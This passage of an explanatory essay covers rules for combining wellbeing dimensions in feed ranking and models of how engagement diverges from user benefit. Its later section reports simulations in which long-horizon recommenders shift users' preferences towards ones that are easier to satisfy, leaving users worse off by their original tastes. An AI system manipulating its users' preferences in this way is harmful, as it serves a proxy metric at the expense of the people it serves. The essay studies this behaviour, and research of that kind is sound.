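| Connection | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Understanding | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Weighted sum, with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.53** |
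| Geometric mean | 0.42 | **0.55** |
| Number of scores below 0.4 | 1 | **0** |

The simplest rule is the weighted sum, which has the same form as the usual ranking formula:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here xⱼ is the score on dimension j, wⱼ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, which puts feed A first. If understanding gets a weight of 0.6, feed B comes first. When mood and connection share the remaining weight equally, feed B moves ahead of feed A once the weight on understanding passes about 0.41.

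A weighted sum trades one dimension against another at a constant rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in mood always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in understanding, even for someone who understands almost nothing to begin with. A weighted sum also can't rank some balanced options first, whatever the weights. For example, if one feed scores 1 on mood and 0 on understanding, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both, the third never ranks first. Its total is 0.4 under any weights that sum to 1, while at least one of the other two totals 0.5 or more.

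The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

Under this rule, the lower a score is, the more the others have to rise to make up for a further fall. If understanding fell by 0.01, mood would have to rise by 0.1 in feed A to compensate, but only by about 0.011 in feed B. A score of zero on any dimension makes the result zero.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses a geometric mean to combine health, education and income in its Human Development Index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin's three scores as 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, so its index is (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean, and UNDP changed it to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. Within education,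 UNDP still takes an arithmetic mean of the schooling children can expect and the schooling adults have had. A designer could similarly let calm and cheerfulness substitute freely for each other within mood, while limiting how far mood can substitute for understanding. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), a benchmark for AI models, uses the geometric mean so that a model's strength in one area can't hide its weakness in another.

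Both means belong to a single family:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + w₃x₃ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the weighted sum. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. With equal weights, feed A ranks first as long as p is above about two-thirds. A designer therefore has to choose how much each dimension matters and how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

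Sabina Alkire and James Foster's method counts shortfalls. Each dimension has a cutoff zⱼ, and a person's shortfall score is the total weight of the dimensions on which they fall below it:

c = the sum of wⱼ over every dimension where xⱼ < zⱼ

The method counts the person as deprived overall if the shortfall score, c, reaches a second threshold, k. With equal weights and a cutoff of 0.4 on every dimension, feed A has a shortfall score of 1/3 and feed B has 0. If k is 1/3, the method flags feed A. If k is 2/3, it flags neither feed, because feed A falls below the cutoff on only one of the three dimensions.

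Counting shortfalls protects people from serious neglect, but it ignores most of the information in the scores. An understanding score of 0.39 counts as a shortfall, the same as a score of 0, but 0.41 does not. Feeds with no shortfalls all tie, so a recommender would need another rule to rank them. It could, for instance, exclude feeds with a shortfall and rank the rest by a weighted sum of their scores.

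The choice of rule matters most for items that score well on some dimensions and badly on others. da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten imaginary countries using the arithmetic mean and 16 other methods, and 13 of the 16 produced rankings that correlated with the mean's at 0.88 or more. The methods disagreed most about two countries designed to be extreme, one with the worst environmental scores and the other with the worst scores on life expectancy, education and income. Posts are probably more like those two than like ordinary countries, since a post can do well on one dimension and contribute nothing to another, as when a good joke teaches nothing.

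### Scales, posts and whole feeds

All these results depend on what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. Suppose the designer decides that 0.5 was the highest level of understanding a feed could produce, and doubles both scores for understanding. Feed A now scores 0.2 and feed B scores 1. With the same equal weights, the arithmetic mean now favours B, by 0.72 to 0.63. Doubling the scores doesn't change the order under the geometric mean, but moving the zero point can. If the designer thought of something much worse than the old zero, and the scores for understanding became 0.55 and 0.75 as a result, the geometric mean would favour A.

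Scales can also hide trade-offs that few people would endorse if they saw them. Under UNDP's formula, one more year of life expectancy raises Benin's Human Development Index by the same amount as about $350 of extra annual income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000 per person, the same year is worth about $6,500. Most of this difference arises because UNDP takes the logarithm of income before combining it with anything else. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) argues that the 2010 formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries, and that most users of the index probably won't realise it.

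Another difficulty is that recommenders usually score posts one at a time. Suppose a joke scores 0.9 on mood and 0.1 on understanding, a lecture scores 0.1 and 0.9, and two dull posts score 0.4 on both. The geometric mean is 0.3 for the joke and the lecture and 0.4 for each dull post, so the recommender would show the dull posts. But if a feed's score on each dimension is the average of its posts' scores, a feed with the joke and the lecture scores 0.5 on both dimensions, which is better than the dull posts' 0.4.

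A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because adding up the scores of separate posts gives the same order as scoring the whole list, which is a practical reason for engineers to like it. A designer who wants to limit substitution between dimensions has to apply the rule to the whole list, which is possible during re-ranking. Strictly, the rule should cover the person's whole life, since someone who reads history every evening doesn't need a music app to improve their understanding.

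### Where the weights can come from

Equal weighting isn't neutral, because its results depend on how the designer divides wellbeing into dimensions. If the designer adds "enjoyment" and each feed gets the same score for it as for mood, feed A's lead over feed B under the arithmetic mean grows from 0.05 to 0.125, although neither feed has changed. Such overlaps are hard to avoid. Ruan and colleagues accept that the dimensions in their framework overlap, including relationships and spiritual wellbeing, and advise against treating the indicators as independent.

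Experts could set the weights instead. In self-driving cars, engineers choose weights for safety, comfort and progress by trying them out in test scenarios. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgement. Wellbeing specialists might have better reasons for their choices, but they disagree about which goods to include, as well as how much weight each should get. Multi-criteria mapping, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe, shows where participants disagree. Each participant weights every criterion, gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score, and can rule out any option that fails a criterion. The interviews take a lot of work and are difficult to repeat consistently across countries and over time.

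Statistical methods can set the weights without anyone directly judging how much each dimension matters. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to indicators that vary a lot and vary together, whether or not they matter most. In the comparison of imaginary countries, it put the country with the worst environmental scores first. Another method gives each case whichever weights make it look best, so both feeds in the example would get full marks, A for its mood score and B for its understanding score.

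A more promising approach is to estimate by regression how strongly each dimension predicts life satisfaction and use the results as weights. But the estimates reflect correlations, and using them as weights assumes that the other dimensions matter only as far as they contribute to life satisfaction. An objective list theorist who thinks understanding is good for people even when it leaves them less satisfied has no reason to accept these weights.

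The right weights may also depend on the product. Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023) hold in *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* that the weight of each objective should depend on the recommender's purpose. A news app could reasonably give understanding more weight than a music app does, even if both had the same users.

### Asking people to trade off parts of their lives

Another approach is to ask people what they would give up for what. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, developed this into a method for building an index. They assume that a person's wellbeing depends on many "aspects" of life, and their index is a weighted sum:

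index = m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ

The weight mⱼ is the aspect's marginal utility, meaning how much the person would value a small increase in it. Economists use prices as weights when they add up goods such as apples and train journeys, but aspects such as family relationships have no price, so the weights have to come from a survey.

Benjamin and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, and from their own discussions. They showed Americans pairs of imaginary options. For example, over the next four years, one option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "much higher" on free choice, with everything else equal. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. Each person saw 30 such choices, 11 of them about their own lives. The main analysis covers 4,608 people and excludes those who finished in under eight minutes, whose answers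 bore little relation to everyone else's.

Because a computer randomly chose which aspects differed and by how much, a regression could estimate each aspect's weight. A coefficient of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from one extreme to the other shifted the average answer by 46 per cent of the scale. The table shows some results for personal choices, with each aspect's rank among 108.

| Aspect | Coefficient | Rank |
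|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Quality of your family relationships | 0.37 | 5 |
| Sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 | 10 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Not feeling stressed | 0.25 | 45 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 | 92 |

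Life satisfaction ranked high, but several aspects that wellbeing surveys rarely cover ranked higher. Feeling happy ranked only 39th. Power over other people, social status, a high relative income and fame after death had coefficients that were negative or close to zero. People may care little about status, or their answers may reflect how they would like to be. When respondents instead voted on imaginary national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest coefficient, 0.39.

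Different groups gave broadly similar answers, with some large exceptions. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among the rest. Life satisfaction ranked 5th among people with higher incomes and 41st among people with lower incomes. The sample was large and varied but not representative, and pooling everyone's answers assumes they would all make the same trade-offs.

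In a later survey, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), 3,358 respondents rated their current level of up to 126 aspects of wellbeing from 0 to 100, then chose between changes from those levels, such as a rise from 58 to 62. Children's health received 67 times the average weight, while life satisfaction received only about twice the average. Respondents also tended to give more weight to aspects that sounded admirable, but this explained only 15 per cent of the variation in weight between aspects. In a revised version based on 896 respondents, Benjamin and colleagues again conclude that people care most about family, money and health. In both versions, preferences varied much more within demographic groups than between them, so a platform couldn't work out someone's weights from their age and sex.

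A platform could not use these weights alone to decide what to rank first, because a feed barely affects some of the things people care about most. The value of a change is the weight multiplied by the size of the effect. If a feed can improve an aspect with a weight of 0.46 by 0.001, the gain is 0.00046. If it can improve an aspect with a weight of 0.13 by 0.05, the gain is 0.0065, about 14 times as much. A platform would therefore need good estimates of its effect on each aspect before it could use any set of weights.

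The index is also reliable only for small changes, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone has feed B, and the geometric mean correctly describes their preferences. At feed B's levels, the marginal utilities of mood, connection and understanding are proportional to 1/0.55, 1/0.6 and 1/0.5. An index with those weights gives feed B a value of 3 and feed A about 3.17, so it favours switching to feed A, although A is clearly worse by the person's own preferences. Asking the person again after the switch would reveal the mistake, because understanding would then be scarce and its weight much higher.

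### Whether trade-off surveys bring the preference theory back

A designer who chose a list of goods because preferences seemed a poor guide may not want to use preferences to set the weights. This is a fair worry about the index as presented in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2017), whose framework "interprets well-being as preference satisfaction". If someone gives understanding no weight, the index implies that feed A is better for them, and including understanding on the list makes no difference.

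Preferences stated in the survey are closer than those inferred from a recommender's logs to the informed or laundered preferences that Harsanyi wanted to count. Someone choosing between more health and more free time isn't reacting to a misleading thumbnail or giving in to a habit they dislike. But the survey doesn't correct for adaptation. A person who has long been lonely may have learned to give friendship little weight, and months of political videos could change how much someone cares about calm.

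A list theorist can follow Hausman and use the same survey only as evidence of how important each good is. The designer could then discount answers from people who had probably adapted to a lack of something, or keep each weight within limits. These limits would need their own justification. If the designer required a weight of at least 0.45 for understanding and divided the rest equally between mood and connection, feed B would rank first however people answered the survey.

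The question put to respondents could also change. Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers who equate welfare with life satisfaction could ask which option would leave respondents more satisfied. A list theorist could ask which option would make for a better life, even if the respondent would not choose it. So we return to the preference theory only if people's preferences ultimately determine the weights. Otherwise somebody else must decide them, which raises the problem of paternalism again.

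### When neither feed seems better

Sometimes no weights are necessary. One feed dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A feed that scored 0.5, 0.55 and 0.45 would be worse than feed B on every dimension, so no sensible rule would rank it first. The feeds that no other feed dominates form the Pareto set. Feeds A and B are both in it, because A is better on mood and connection and B is better on understanding.

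Dominance gets less useful as the number of dimensions grows. If 1,000 posts had unrelated scores on three dimensions, the Pareto set would contain about 29 of them on average. With six dimensions, it would contain about 270. A recommender would still need some way to order those posts.

Some philosophers think there may be no correct weights. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The classic case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't say whether feed A or feed B is better for them, and A's mood score then rises from 0.90 to 0.92. If the feeds had been equally good, the improved A would be better than B, so if the person still can't say which is better, the feeds weren't equally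 good.

A single score can't represent a hard choice. It must rank A above B, B above A or the two exactly equal, and if they are equal, any improvement to one puts it ahead. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. Computing the Pareto set doesn't help them recognise one, because an option can be in the set and still be obviously worse than another. In his example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be in the set, since each serves an aim that the other doesn't.

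A system that ranks posts has to trade some goods off against others, even if nobody chooses the weights, because any order will favour some goods over others. Fixed weights also have the advantage of keeping the system's choices consistent. Without them, a system that treats two options, A and B, as incomparable might move someone at random from A to B, and then at random from B to a slightly worse version of A. Each step can seem acceptable, but the person ends up with something worse than they started with.

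However, the reply doesn't show that the goods are comparable. The weights may only be a way to reach a decision, in which case the score doesn't measure how well someone is doing. If feed A beats feed B by 0.60 to 0.55 on equal weights but loses on other weights, the company can report that it chose A, but it shouldn't claim that A improved people's wellbeing. A more cautious designer could agree on a range of reasonable weights and count one feed as better only if it wins across the whole range. If the weight on understanding ranges from 0.2 to 0.35 and the rest is divided equally among the other dimensions, feed A always wins. If it ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, neither feed wins across the whole range, and the designer could let the user decide, for example with a slider.

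How much a hard choice matters depends on what is at stake. Wang thinks it is fine to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in a case like the one Sartre's student faced. The order of two posts usually matters much less than a holiday, but a policy that favours mood over understanding in billions of such choices is not so trivial.

People can take their time settling the policy, even though the system has to rank posts in milliseconds. Wang describes how researchers in the United States simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and recorded how each affected deaths, travel distances and differences in access between regions. They discarded the dominated rules and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once chosen, a rule ranks patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available. A platform could choose its weights in the same way.

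### One person's goods and many people's

The trade-offs discussed so far are between different parts of one person's life. It is a separate question whether a gain for one person can make up for a loss to someone else. According to Jannach and Abdollahpouri, most research on recommenders with several objectives balances averages over all users. If a change adds 2 points to the connection scores of 90 users and takes 15 points from those of the other 10, the average rises by 0.3 points, even though the 10 users have lost a great deal and get nothing from the others' gains.

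The result also depends on whether a designer averages over people or combines the dimensions first. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 on mood and 0.1 on connection, and Ben scores 0.1 on mood and 0.9 on connection. The average over both people is 0.5 on each dimension, so the geometric mean of the averages is 0.5. But the geometric mean of each person's own scores is only 0.3. Averaging over people first hides that each of them scores low on one dimension.

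The Human Development Index averages over people first. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers each dimension's score according to how unequally people share in it. This reduces Nepal's index from 0.622 to 0.437. UNDP acknowledges that even this version can't detect when the same people do badly on several dimensions, because the data for each dimension come from different sources. Alkire and Foster's method can, because it counts each person's shortfalls before it combines people:

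M = H × I

H is the share of people who count as deprived, I is their average shortfall score, and M is the product of the two. If one shortfall is enough to count as deprived, and 30 users in 100 fall short on one of three dimensions while another 10 fall short on two, then H is 0.40, I is about 0.42 and M is about 0.17. A platform could reduce M by helping the users with the most shortfalls, even if the average user noticed no difference.

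A personalised feed can use different weights for each user, but the company still has to compare users when it decides whether to launch a change for everyone. The economist Marc Fleurbaey's equivalent income is one way to do this without imposing the same weights on everybody. It is the income y* for which the following holds:

(y*, r) is exactly as good as (y, x), by the person's own preferences

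Here y is the person's actual income, x is their actual situation in other respects, such as health and friendships, and r is a reference situation that is the same for everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben both earn $3,000 a month and are equally lonely, and the reference situation includes good friendships. Ana would be just as well off, in her own view, with $2,200 and good friends, so her equivalent income is $2,200. Ben would give up only $100 for good friends, so his is $2,900. By this measure Ana is worse off, because loneliness matters more to her.

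For one person choosing between feeds, equivalent income reproduces the order of that person's preferences, so it is mainly useful for comparing people. Benjamin and colleagues build only a personal index and leave combining people's indexes to others, but they consider approaches like Fleurbaey's the most promising. The result depends on the reference situation. If the reference were a lonely life, Ana and Ben would both have an equivalent income of $3,000 and count as equally well off. Another problem is that if Ben cares little about friends because he has given up hope of making any, his resignation makes him count as better off.

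## Mathematical models of the gap between behaviour and benefit

Any rule for combining dimensions of wellbeing needs estimates of how much good a feed does, but platforms mostly record behaviour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data, especially on high-volume platforms, disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions, and that algorithms therefore learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out whether a platform could detect this difference in its own records.

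### Sessions that last too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who finds that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1, which reacts only to the current item, and a deliberate system 2, which looks ahead. They treat system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants. They also assume the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so any harm in the model arises because the platform misreads behaviour, not because it pursues profit.

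The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the person still wants more.
- W is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the person still wants more. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

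A session has two parts. While the person still wants more, they watch one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the person has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. They watch at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which gives p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

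expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the person does not open it, and both quantities are zero.

The table applies these formulas to six invented feeds, with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
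| Holds the person's interest for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Moreish but more valuable | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Padded | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the original session from 5 items to 9. One raises utility from 5 to 9 and the other cuts it to 1, but a platform that looked only at session length would count them as equal successes.

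If the platform keeps making the original feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when they average 10 items and the person's utility is zero. Any further increase makes the person quit, so engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions leaves its user no better off than if they had never opened the app.

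The sudden exit depends on people judging the app correctly. Someone who believed p was 0.5 when it was really 0.85 would expect to gain 4 from each visit but would lose about 0.7. They would keep coming back until they noticed, so real users might stay long after an app began making them worse off.

Moreishness isn't always bad. The fifth feed is more moreish than the original, but its better items make up for the wasted time. The padded feed does harm even without impulsiveness, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising engagement goes wrong in their model, the most engaging feed differs from the best feed for the user in one of two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it takes longer to satisfy the user and gives less value per item.

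They also show when engagement is a good guide. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, and the average value per item is always within 0.05 of 2. If people watch about 5 items of the best feed, which gives them a utility of roughly 5, maximising engagement instead lowers that utility by at most about 0.6. A platform whose content meets these conditions could rely on session length, but it can't use session length to check that the conditions hold.

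### When a view hides how much someone valued it

Maximising views can also lose value even when users don't act on impulse, because a view counts the same however much the viewer gained from it. In a hypothetical example, an app shows each of its 100 users one video a day. All of them will watch the popular video, which is worth 1 to each of them. Only 10 will watch the niche video, but it is worth 20 to each of them. Showing everyone the popular video for 30 days produces 3,000 views and a total value of 3,000.

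The app could instead show everyone the niche video on the first day, see which 10 people watch it, and show it only to them from then on. It would lose 90 views on the first day, 3 per cent of the month's total. The total value would rise to 8,610, about 99 per cent of what the app could have achieved by knowing everyone's tastes from the start. This test would not help an app that counts only views, because everybody already watches the popular video. Real users' tastes change, so a platform would have to repeat the test and lose more views.

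### What a platform could learn from its own data

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out how moreish a feed is, including adding reminders to take a break. In the model, a reminder is an item with little value and little appeal to system 1, and it does nothing to satisfy whatever the person came for. Mixing items averages their parameters. If one item in ten of the "more moreish" feed becomes a reminder with v = 0, q = 1 and p = 0, the feed has v = 1.8, q = 0.82 and p = 0.72. Sessions fall from 9 items to 8.1, and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. In the original feed, the same reminders make sessions slightly longer and lower utility from 5 to 4.4, because people using that feed didn't need help to stop. If reminders make people leave, that is evidence the feed was moreish.

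If people's survey ratings of their sessions rise with session length at first and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. If sessions get longer while the number of visitors falls, that suggests people with better alternatives have left. A platform could also compare how autoplay affects different types of content. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably more moreish. Each of these inferences depends on assumptions about how the feature or survey works, which session data alone can't confirm.

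### Good items that nobody picks

*Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A recommender that ranked films only by how good they were for this person would have kept recommending it even though they weren't watching it.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores, for enrichment (its real value to the person) and temptation (its immediate appeal). The person picks the available option with the highest value of:

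λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight the person gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. The options include whatever the person could do away from the platform. The table uses invented numbers for some of Anwar and colleagues' examples, with λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science programme | 6 | 6 | 6 |
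| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: revising for an exam | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the person would otherwise gamble, they will still gamble when the platform recommends the lecture. If it recommends the popular science programme, they find that tempting enough to choose over gambling, and they gain 6. If the platform adds cat videos to the list, they pick those instead and gain only 1. In standard models an extra recommendation does no harm, since people can ignore it, but here it can remove most of the benefit.

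For a student who should be revising, the popular science programme is a bad recommendation, because it would replace something worth 12 with something worth 6. The lecture is better precisely because the student won't watch it. Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows all the scores, the best policy in each round is to recommend the item with the highest value of:

P × (enrichment of the item) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the alternatives)

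where P is the chance that the person picks the item. To use this formula, a platform has to know what people would do without it and how good that would be for them. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys about life away from the platform. They estimate the other quantities by comparing ratings with choices, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it.

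In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, Anwar and colleagues' policy did better than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. When the platform's items were better than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings, because tempting items at least kept people away from something worse. A further test used ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating website. The site has no record of which films people turned down, so the researchers had to simulate the choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show whether people behave that way. The model fits Netflix or YouTube better than Instagram or X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

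### Inferring utility from return visits

Perhaps people's decisions to come back are more deliberate than their decisions to keep scrolling. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, try to infer utility from the timing of visits. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a person visits is:

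rate(t) = μ + the sum over past sessions of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visits and s is the time since the past session. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull of system 1, and a₁ depends on how moreish the session was. The second is the deliberate pull of system 2, and a₂ depends on how useful the session was. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of moreishness fades faster. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values in most of their experiments, less than 2 per cent of the impulsive pull remains after one unit of time, compared with 37 per cent of the deliberate pull.

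In this model, a₁ and a₂ are also the expected numbers of extra visits that a session directly triggers. A moreish session with a₁ = 0.3 brings the person back as often as a useful one with a₂ = 0.3, only sooner. A platform that judges changes by the number of sessions, as Meta mostly does for Instagram's ranking, would value the two equally, because the information about utility is in the timing of the return visits.

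Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, standard statistical estimation can separate the two effects. The proof assumes that the effects fade at different rates and that sessions contain sufficiently varied content. It also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a recommender that learns from each visit. In simulations, ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by a mixture of utility and moreishness achieved about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

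One of these experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A person opening an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. A platform would probably have to pool the records of similar people, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but would then learn more about the group than about each person.

When the two effects fade at the same rate, the method cannot separate them. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from the model for a related reason, since an addicted person's visits may have little to do with how good the last session was. The method can also underestimate benefit. Someone who finds a job through a job site has no reason to return for years, so the most useful session would be followed by almost no visits. Return visits are better evidence of benefit for a news app, because people can have a new reason to use it every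 day.

### How much foresight users need

The user in these models responds to the platform without trying to influence it, but real users sometimes skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worthwhile. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement, given what it has learned about the user.

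In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music app to play calm music while working, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs hold their attention for longer, so the algorithm prefers them. Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to this person at each step and the singer's songs are worth 8, and that the person values each step at a fraction γ of the one before. Accepting the singer's songs indefinitely is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing one song, and getting calm music from then on, is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed:

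r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 steps

where r is the value of each kind of music. People with a shorter horizon play the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm never learns that they want anything else. If the songs were worth 9.5, the necessary horizon would be 20 steps, so it takes the most foresight to correct the algorithm when each mistake costs the least. These small losses could still add up over thousands of sessions.

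The condition applies to people whose tastes are too rare to affect what the algorithm recommends by default. If enough other users want calm music while they work, the algorithm will offer it from the start, and nobody needs much foresight.

Shirali finds that a small, deliberate effort makes steering easier. Suppose the person can press a button that takes 1 unit of effort and does nothing except show that they don't want the song. If the singer's songs hold them twice as long as calm music does, the necessary horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because people can express disapproval without giving up all of the singer's songs. X's "not interested" option, which carries a large negative weight in its ranking, is similar. But the model assumes that users know which music is better for them and that the algorithm has exact information about how each kind of user behaves. A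 person who pressed the button and saw no change might reasonably stop pressing it.

### Optimisers that gain by changing preferences

People may also deliberately ignore some recommendations to limit how far their preferences drift. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models this behaviour. The platform in that model prefers passive users because it benefits from what people consume.

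Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain why a recommender might push preferences in a particular direction (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item's features as another list, xₜ. They model engagement as how well the two match, measured by the dot product uₜ · xₜ. A recommender that maximises total engagement over a long period gets more engagement by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for them, or because people who strongly hold them engage more.

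The earlier woodworker example shows how the length of the period matters. Suppose its scores measure monthly engagement, and the person's tastes take three months to change.

| Total engagement after | Woodworking feed | Politics feed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 × 6 + 3 × 7 = 39 | 3 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 36 |
| 12 months | 3 × 6 + 9 × 7 = 81 | 3 × 3 + 9 × 9 = 90 |

A system that maximises engagement over six months will choose woodworking, while one that maximises it over a year will choose politics, because the later gains outweigh three months of low engagement. Nobody has to program the second system to change users' tastes for this to happen.

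Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise long-term engagement. A third did the same, but with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table shows the total engagement each one produced and what the same items would have been worth under two other sets of preferences.

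| Preferences used to value the items | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users would have been slightly better off with nothing, judged by their original preferences. The short-term recommender also shifted preferences, but less. With the penalty, the recommended items suited users' original preferences far better.

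Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but it is about 30 per cent of the engagement the long-term recommender achieved. Companies that launch changes to gain a few hundredths of a per cent in sessions would be reluctant to accept that loss. The simulation can't show how often real platforms shift preferences this way, because they designed it so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

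The penalty adds the values in the second and third rows of the table to the recommender's objective. It is cautious by design and discourages harmless changes, such as a growing love of jazz, along with harmful ones. Random recommendations are meant to approximate life without a recommender, but they still depend on the catalogue. If most of an app's videos were about politics, a random feed would also push people towards politics, and that shift would count as natural under the penalty.

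A real platform can't observe preferences, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of what users saw and chose. When they used it to train new recommenders, the penalised one still did much better than the unpenalised one. But the estimates depend on the assumption that users choose according to a version of Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as random noise. If somebody began to scroll more impulsively while wanting the same things as before, the estimates could wrongly show a change in taste. Adding a model of impulsive choice would be a natural next step, although the platform would then have to estimate more hidden quantities from the same clicks.

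### Utility as one known number

Most of these models assume that the deliberate self knows how much each item is worth, and that this worth is a single number. Behaviour doesn't reveal that number to the platform. Anwar and colleagues say explicitly that enrichment could stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else. Their results hold in every case, so the mathematics is widely applicable, but it gives designers no guidance about what to measure.

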